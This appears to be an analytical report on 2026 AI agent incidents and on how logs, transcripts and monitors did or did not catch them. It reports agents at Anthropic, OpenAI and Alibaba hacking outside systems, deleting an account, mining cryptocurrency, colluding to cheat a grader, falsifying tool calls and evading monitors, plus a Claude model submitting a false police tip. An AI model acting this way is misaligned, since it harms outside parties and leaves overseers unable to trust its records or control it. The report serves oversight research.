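The transcripts were about as good as an investigator could hope for. They contained the tool calls, the results and the reasoning text, and Anthropic later found that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but it later persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

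In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations, in some cases as they ran, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can catch common behavior but often misses rare events. Two of the three incidents occurred in a single run each, so a random 5% sample would have had a 5% chance of including each one. It would also have had about an 81% chance of missing all four of the Opus 4.7 runs.

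Reading every transcript the next day would have been too late to prevent the damage. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model found the real company at action 1,816. It had downloaded all the users' email addresses by action 1,861, and it deleted a user's account at around action 1,911. The runs in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. If this run's roughly 2,074 actions were evenly spaced, a monitor would have had about 30 to 90 minutes after the model found the company to prevent the deletion.

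### A fourth incident and a wider scan

Anthropic's July review missed an incident. The company had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts so that it could publish quickly, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside party's systems, changed their settings and read one person's private information.

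This transcript contained an unusually clear warning. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable, recognized that it could no longer solve the task, and tried to abort. The abort command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured, and the model tried to give up seven more times. A rule that alerted staff whenever an abort command failed would have caught this without anyone having to judge the model's intentions.

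Anthropic found the incident more than six months after the run, and could do so only because it still had the transcript. A company that kept its logs for only the six months the AI Act requires might have deleted the transcript by then.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

| Search | Transcripts covered | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 runs with suspected internet access | Search by an AI agent | Three incidents, the earliest from April |
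| August | Runs that the July search had overlooked | Scan of the newly found transcripts | A fourth incident, from January |
| By September 9 | About 481 million, from security tests, other evaluations, training and subagents | Scan for signs of internet access, then review by Claude | The same four incidents, and none as severe |

The last search had two stages. The first looked for signs such as public network addresses and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to read in the second. Filtering first reduced the expensive work of reading transcripts with Claude, but 9.2 million was still far too many for people to check. If Claude had wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand, staff would have had to read about 9,200 harmless transcripts.

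The scan found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it can detect similar cases. It's weaker evidence that the scan can detect other kinds of misconduct, because a first stage that looks for internet access would miss an agent that deleted a colleague's files on an internal server or falsified its test results. The transcripts also came from Anthropic's own testing and training, so they can't show how often Claude misbehaves when customers use it.

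### The same transcripts, read twice

In July, Anthropic wrote that the incidents in the transcripts were closer to a failure of its harness and operations than to a failure of the model's alignment, because Claude had believed that the systems it attacked were part of a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

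In the second analysis, the researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript of its run, changed one piece of evidence and recorded what it did next. For Opus 4.7, they measured how often the model went on to interact with the real company's systems.

| Change to the transcript | Share of reruns in which Opus 4.7 continued |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A domain record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
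| A notice on the target system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A firm message from the operator that access was prohibited | 0% |

The model's behavior changed substantially when it saw evidence that it lacked permission, but hardly at all when it saw more evidence that the company was real. Most of the remaining activity after the notice was reading, such as browsing public pages. These results fit the model's reasoning, in which it described the site as real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

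Mythos 5, by contrast, was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when it saw extra signs that it was on the real internet, but it carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the run, without the preceding steps. These copies were much more likely than the original to interpret the results as coming from a real system. The log therefore contained evidence that the model could recognize but had explained away during the run.

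The models' answers to later questions were less reliable. Opus 4.7 answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had permission to access the company's system. When the researchers asked who had granted this permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that the permission did not cover one. Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

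Experiments like these need the full text of the run and access to the model. Someone with only the tool-call log could have found out what Opus 4.7 downloaded and deleted, but would have had little basis to choose between Anthropic's two explanations.

### Running monitors on the old transcripts

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the three July incidents. In its offline monitor, Claude Opus 4.8 reviews transcripts after the fact, and a second stage filters what it flags. The auto-mode classifier in Claude Code checks each action before it runs and can block it.

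| Incident | Actions flagged by the offline monitor | Actions the auto-mode classifier would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 1%, or about 50% without the reasoning text | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 50% during the attack | 55% |
| Research model | Only after the model wrote that it had caused harm | 7% |

Although the offline monitor flagged one in every hundred actions over a long run, Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated and therefore permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

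That runs against OpenAI's 2025 finding that monitors do much better when they can read the reasoning. In the research model's case, however, only the reasoning revealed the attack. The monitor did not flag any of the tool calls or results, perhaps because the transcript alone gave little sign that the actions had harmed anyone. A company that hid the reasoning from its monitor to catch another case like Mythos 5 would risk missing another like the research model's. It could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate a flag from either version, but this would produce more false alarms.

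Anthropic was not already using its strictest tools here because of false alarms. Its cybersecurity classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in every incident, but they are meant to block hacking and would also stop most legitimate security exercises. The percentages in the table come from runs that Anthropic already knew to be harmful, so they don't show how many harmless runs each monitor would flag.

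After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says it reliably catches the behavior in these incidents, but it was designed with these cases in mind, and the next incident may look different. Anthropic also modified the version it uses during training so that models would not learn to evade it, the risk Hochberg's model describes.

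### Flags and the people who handle them

A flag helps only if someone acts on it. Anthropic trains its models on many automatically scored practice tasks, and monitors look for tasks that a model can cheat on. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating these tasks faster than it could vet them. A person had to decide each flagged case, and staff began to fall behind on fixing the problems. In some cases, reviewers wrongly dismissed flags as false positives, much as Société Générale's control staff had closed their alerts about Kerviel, and the faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

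In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month. During that time, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems and put the flagged ones back only after fixing them.

At least once, developers also read the records early enough to undo a problem. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model still in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version of the model. Nobody could have undone the attack on the real company's database this way.

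A system can also keep a transcript without recording that it was flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case involving chats rather than agents. Until April 2026, a setting on the platforms where outside workers rated Claude's answers turned off both the blocking of dangerous exchanges and the logging of flagged ones. About 50,000 people had access. Finding the dangerous exchanges later would have required searching the raw transcripts of about 133 million chats.

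### A false tip to the police

On July 18, five days before Anthropic began its first review, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

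Anthropic's instructions had prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. A monitor that checked each call against those rules might therefore have allowed this submission. A reader would have needed the text the model submitted, and ideally the page it was responding to, to recognize that the tip was false. A log without arguments and results would have shown an ordinary browser action that succeeded.

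Anthropic had a record of the tip in its transcript, and the police website had stored the submission but marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on October 7, and only then found it in the site's records. The model had sent the tip 81 days earlier, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

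The spam filter prevented any harm to the investigation, but neither Anthropic nor the model could have relied on it. If the site had forwarded the tip, detectives could have spent weeks on it before Anthropic contacted them.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required payment. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four earlier incidents and says they had minimal impact. This is consistent with its September statement that it had found nothing else as serious.

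The tip predates the monitors Anthropic built in August, so it isn't evidence that they failed. But Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior, so it evidently did not yet trust the new monitors to catch it on their own.

### METR's view of the monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models is low, partly because monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop a model that misbehaved. Anthropic considers mitigation likely for harm from known misalignment, but only somewhat likely for harm from a severe and pervasive flaw that nobody has discovered.

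Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

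They also thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. Readers can't check those examples, but the judgment fits what Anthropic published in September about the offline monitor, which flagged little of the most worrying incident.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. It rests entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not examine transcripts or test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but METR says it did neither. Anthropic's feedback on the draft led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions.

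METR has access to much more information in its separate investigation of the four hacking incidents. Under an agreement Anthropic announced in September, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with METR staff. The initial term is eight weeks. If the access extends to the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage of the scan set aside, METR could estimate how much the scan missed by having a random sample of them read closely.

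## Incidents reconstructed from logs, and agents that altered their records

As far as anyone has found, the transcripts of Anthropic's hacking incidents were accurate. In a similar incident at OpenAI in July 2026, some agents falsified tool calls in their own transcripts. The agents were taking a hacking test when they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators could compare OpenAI's transcripts with the agents' messages to one another and with Hugging Face's own reconstruction, so the case is an unusually good test of each kind of record.

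### A hacking test that reached another company

On July 7, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. In its tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of these were probably impossible. Agents with such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They found that they could leave messages for one another through a shared service for installing software, and about 1,200 of them did so.

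On July 11, agents from the board broke into Hugging Face's production systems, mostly to learn how the test's grader worked. About 700 agents took part before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. Roughly 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The figures for the agents come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three investigators work for METR and the other works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

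### Three records of one attack

| | OpenAI's transcripts | The message board | Hugging Face's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | OpenAI's evaluation system | The agents' own messages | Agent logs from a hijacked outside sandbox, matched with platform logs |
| Size | About 1,300 runs, many of them millions of tokens long | About 63,000 messages and 6,000 files | About 17,600 actions |
| Reasoning text | Yes | No | No |
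| Time of each action | No | Yes | Yes |
| Known gaps | Activity lost in container resets, and runs cut short | Messages sent through other channels | Commands that Hugging Face could not decipher |
| Could agents have changed it? | They falsified some tool calls | Possibly, once they had administrator rights | Possibly, since they had administrator rights on the sandbox |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated an attack without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face gave the attacker's action log, which then held over 17,000 events, to AI agents for analysis. Commercial models refused the work because the log was full of attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Within hours it had a timeline, a list of the credentials the attacker had touched, and a way to separate real damage from decoys.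 It could tell that the attacker was an automated agent system, but not which model was behind it. It suspected either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of a longer timeline that Hugging Face published after learning of OpenAI's role. Much of the timeline depends on some of the agents' logs, which Hugging Face was lucky to retrieve while fighting off the intrusion. The logs came from an outside sandbox that the agents had taken over and worked from. The agents had full control of the sandbox and could have altered the logs. Matching the logs with Hugging Face's own platform records makes them more credible, although the agents had also broken into parts of that platform.

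Hugging Face inferred that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions, but the transcripts suggest that most were mainly after the grader. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted the grader's code, information about the grader or direct access to it, while 89 wanted a solution or other agents' past runs. The grader was the main target for about 60%, and solutions or past runs were for about 30%. Nobody checked these labels in detail, but they fit the messages on the board. Hugging Face had correctly concluded from the agents' actions that they were trying to cheat, but it needed OpenAI's records to learn what most of them were after.

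The agents' messages stayed on the message board, so it serves as a log even though it was never meant to be one. It shows how the agents divided up the work, which would be hard to see in any one transcript. It doesn't reliably show who wrote each message, because agents chose their own names and anyone could post under any name. On July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action. At least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys so that others could verify their messages, but they signed only 429 messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

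OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a week after agents gained administrator rights over the service that stored it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed. They think it unlikely that anyone materially altered the board, though they can't rule it out.

### Checking the transcripts against the board

Wijk and colleagues also used the board to test whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 random messages and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the call that had posted each one. The agent found the exact call for 93 messages and the probable author of six more, but could not identify an author for the last one. In most of the six probable cases, the transcript had ended before the message appeared or a container reset had erased the activity. The researchers concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well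 over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it.

The same kind of check had exposed a serious gap earlier in the investigation. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When it repeated the message test on a larger sample, it found that these transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, whether the run mentioned the board's location. An investigator with only the first set could not easily have noticed that most of the activity was missing.

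Matching messages to tool calls also puts some limit on how many posts the agents could have hidden. If they had concealed many posts behind falsified calls, more messages would have lacked a matching call. But matching can't detect a falsified call that hid a file read or a network connection, because those actions left no message on the board.

### The alarms and what followed

| Date | Signal | What staff found | What they did |
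|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A port sweep, in which a program probes machines for open connections | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using the software service as a message board and a route into the network | Let the run continue |
| July 5 | An alert after heavy agent traffic had made the service unavailable late on July 4 | Someone had gained administrator-level control of the service | Took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7 |
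| July 19 | Unusual identity-related requests linked to the service | Agents were taking over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Began stopping ExploitGym runs that day |

All three alarms came from infrastructure monitoring, and none came from a person or program reading what the agents had written, although the transcripts contained far more explicit evidence. At the time, OpenAI mainly used its reasoning monitors on the coding agents its staff used, not on research runs like these.

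The June 27 alarm let responders trace the port sweep to the right evaluation and find the message board, one day after agents had first gained administrator rights. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. An internal team had also noticed board activity and forbidden internet access around May 26. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or why it mattered. The company had the information but had not put it together, much like the controllers who dealt with Kerviel's trades one at a time.

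The July 5 alarm was partly an accident, since the agents had not meant to overload the service. A less active group might have kept its access longer. OpenAI fixed the flaws responders had found, but agents soon found others. The earliest transcripts that Wijk and colleagues saw from the restarted tests begin around 21:00 UTC on July 7. An agent had reached the public internet by 00:06, and agents were using a new message board by the following afternoon.

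On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store. These included credentials for the sensors of the OpenAI security monitoring tool that had raised the alert, which might have let the agents interfere with it. The technical report does not describe any such interference.

That alert was not directly about Hugging Face. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, it did so as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it found out that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face had also found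 the address of OpenAI's software service in its own investigation. The attacker was identified only when the two companies' records were compared, nine days after the break-in, although the explanation was already in OpenAI's transcripts, where no one had read it.

Hugging Face noticed the attack much sooner. Its system uses a language model to sort security signals, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. The attack happened mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

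### Would reasoning monitors have caught it?

OpenAI has since extended its reasoning monitors to training and evaluation runs. It says the current system, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also ran the reviewer from its Codex product on some of the old transcripts and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

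The claim about paging is plausible. The OpenAI agents had been using the new board for about two and a half days before they first extracted data from a Hugging Face server. They also reasoned explicitly about cheating and often wrote that what they were doing was out of bounds, whereas Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's offline monitor.

But OpenAI tested the monitors after it knew what had happened, and it doesn't say how many harmless runs they would have flagged. In an evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, a 1% false-positive rate would mean hundreds of false alarms.

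Paging the team also wouldn't have stopped the agents by itself. Staff received an alert on June 27, understood it fairly well and let the run continue. OpenAI's new response rules address that failure more directly than its monitors do. The company now expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Falsified tool calls

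Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to obtain correct flags without solving their tasks. Many tried to make their transcripts look like honest solutions, largely because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would search each transcript for evidence that the agent had used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag.

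Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as a classifier to search all the transcripts for this behavior. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also covered other interference with the grader. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls. One of them shows a simple command that never ran, with an output that differs from the word the command would have printed.

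In the later cases, the transcript could show one command while the computer ran another. This is more serious than a false summary, which an investigator can check against the tool calls. A hash chain would not have helped, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them.

The falsification had limits. An agent's preparations for it were visible in the transcript, and the agent could not use the method to receive output that the transcript didn't show or to remove anything already recorded. An investigator who finds the preparations therefore knows roughly where the trustworthy part of the transcript ends.

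Every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small test and easy to recognize. They looked for agents that had falsified calls more subtly, or had falsified many calls to achieve a larger goal, and found none. Still, several agents seem to have crashed their own runs with these tests.

Agents also tried to change existing records. Many had seen their flag in a way they expected the grader to penalize, and wanted to remove the evidence. They edited log files they could reach, but the transcripts did not come from those files, as the agents usually recognized. Redwood Research reports that the investigators saw no successful edit of the transcripts' real source between July 7 and July 13.

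A search found no attempts by the agents to manipulate their reasoning text, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read their plans there. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. They suggest that the agents may have learned in training not to worry about graders reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid rewarding or penalizing it. The reasoning text was often the best evidence that a tool call was false. In the case with the wrong word, the agent wrote excitedly that the trick had worked.

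The agents aimed nearly all of their tampering at the automated grader. The investigators found only rare and fairly weak attempts to deceive people, such as a malicious change to Hugging Face's code that an agent described as temporary diagnostics. This is some evidence about what the agents wanted, but it is less reassuring about the records, because a false output misleads a human reader just as well as a grader. Between three and six of the agents considered reporting the problem to a person, but none did.

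### Can OpenAI and METR both be right?

OpenAI's technical report and the independent investigation came out on the same day and seem to contradict each other. Wijk and colleagues write that agents altered outputs "in our actual transcripts". OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

Both statements could be true if "affected" means changing an entry after the system had stored it. Nobody has found a case of that. The system would have stored the sandbox's output exactly as it was returned, but that output was sometimes false. On this reading, OpenAI's statement covers only half of integrity, that entries stay as written.

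They could also both be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received. A separate log of the model's requests, for example, would still show what the model had asked for, but not that a different command had run. A log of results would need an independent way to capture what happened in the sandbox. OpenAI doesn't say which logs it means. Wijk and colleagues guess that a grader checking for cheating would have used transcripts like theirs.

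ExploitGym had no transcript check, so the tampering could not have changed a score through one. That would make OpenAI's statement correct about graders, but not very informative.

A difference in what each side observed is a less convincing explanation. OpenAI's sentence appears in a broader discussion of cheating in training and evaluation, and it covers only the attempts OpenAI had seen. But the investigators sent OpenAI a draft with their new findings on August 19, a week before both reports came out, so OpenAI had time to explain how its statement fitted with the 96 transcripts. The investigators could not address OpenAI's statement because they did not see its report before publication.

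The two statements conflict if OpenAI's monitors read the same transcripts and a false output counts as an effect. In that case the investigators have the stronger evidence, because they give a count and describe individual cases. OpenAI's statement probably does not mean that its monitors saw a true account of every tool call. OpenAI could settle the matter by saying which record its monitors read and comparing that record with host telemetry from the 96 runs, if it kept any.

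### How far to trust the reconstruction

The transcripts did not record the time of each call, which even Claude Code's basic export includes. OpenAI said it could not recover these times within the limits on time and computing power. Wijk and colleagues estimated them by finding moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance in a web server's reply, and assuming that the steps between those moments were evenly spaced. OpenAI did retrieve 20 exact times, which the researchers used to check the method. The estimates were mostly good, but a single slow command could shift many of them. Claims about which agent did something first are therefore less certain than the overall order of events.

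Container resets erased an estimated 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they joined the board. A reset also returned the agent to an earlier state. One agent wrote that it could see messages it had posted but did not remember sending. Its transcript no longer contained the messages either, so they remained only on the board.

The count of falsified calls is almost certainly too low. The classifier missed several cases that the investigators knew about, including one by the agent that had founded the main board. An earlier search for deception had found no falsified calls, and the investigators realized only on their third visit that some attempts had succeeded. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they might have reported that agents wanted to tamper with their transcripts but never managed to.

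Wijk and colleagues could read only a small part of the material themselves, so they used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI provided free. The model's agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. When an analysis agent described the malicious change to Hugging Face's code, it did not make clear that the change was deceptive. A second agent suggested that the first had made the episode sound too serious, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

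GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have. Their concern is reasonable, given that Lynch and colleagues found biased judges. Running some of the searches with another company's model would have been a useful check, at least on the most important counts.

OpenAI set limits on the investigation too. It chose the dates, agreed on the seven questions with the investigators, supplied all the data and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. They could not question the research model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

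The end date matters most for the question of tampering, because the investigation stopped at July 13 and agents gained much deeper access to OpenAI's infrastructure on July 19. If any agent edited the real source of the transcripts, it probably did so after the period that outsiders could examine. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule this out.

### The ROME training incident

An earlier case occurred at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, during the training of ROME, a model for agents that write code and use tools. *Let It Flow*, a December 2025 paper, reports that the first warning came early one morning, when Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach internal systems, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

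The researchers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. When the violations recurred without a clear pattern, the researchers compared the times of the firewall alerts with their system records and the agent's training traces. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular runs, in which the agent had made the tool calls that caused it. Without being asked, the agent had opened a connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining.

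The team could not tell from the firewall records alone that an agent was responsible, and the traces alone had not alerted anyone. They worked out what had happened by matching the two sets of records by time. This would have been harder with the OpenAI transcripts, which lacked the times of individual calls.

ROME's actions seem to have been recorded as ordinary tool calls, so the traces were informative once someone knew where to look. The paper describes the incident only briefly and doesn't give the number of runs involved. The incident is good evidence that an agent can do this in training without instructions, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

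### Tampering that nobody noticed

The count of 96 falsified transcripts is a lower bound because the classifier may have missed some. If it caught a fraction d of them, the true number was about 96/d.

| Share of cases caught | Falsified transcripts | Share of about 1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 9% |
| 50% | 192 | 15% |
| 25% | 384 | 30% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The share caught will also differ between crude tests and careful falsification, and it could be close to zero for tampering that removes its own traces. Wijk and colleagues argue that if agents had managed anything so ambitious, there should also have been cases of medium severity, and they found none. The argument is sensible, but it depends on the classifier being able to recognize medium-severity cases, and with none found, that ability has not been demonstrated.

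The 7% also can't be applied to other agents. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts because the agent had found the message board, where others were sharing tools for falsifying calls. Agents in the same evaluation that never found the board may have tampered far less. A coding agent fixing a test for a customer has different access and usually no reason to think about a grader, so its rate could be lower still. No incident report gives a figure for such agents.

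Cases also become public only after somebody notices them. ROME's agent triggered a firewall, and OpenAI's agents swept ports, overloaded a server and broke into a company with its own security team. Agents that quietly altered a record and harmed no outsider are much less likely to be reported, so published incidents probably overrepresent agents that caused obvious disruption. Companies decide what to disclose about events that affected only their own systems.

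Researchers could plant falsified calls in real transcripts, as the red team in the study by Senator and colleagues did with invented insiders, and measure the share that reviewers miss. To find out how often tampering happens, they could compare each tool call in a random sample of ordinary runs with what the operating system recorded. If 300 random runs showed no mismatch, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. This comparison needs host telemetry that the agent cannot reach, and OpenAI says it is adding more host-level sensors to its research systems.
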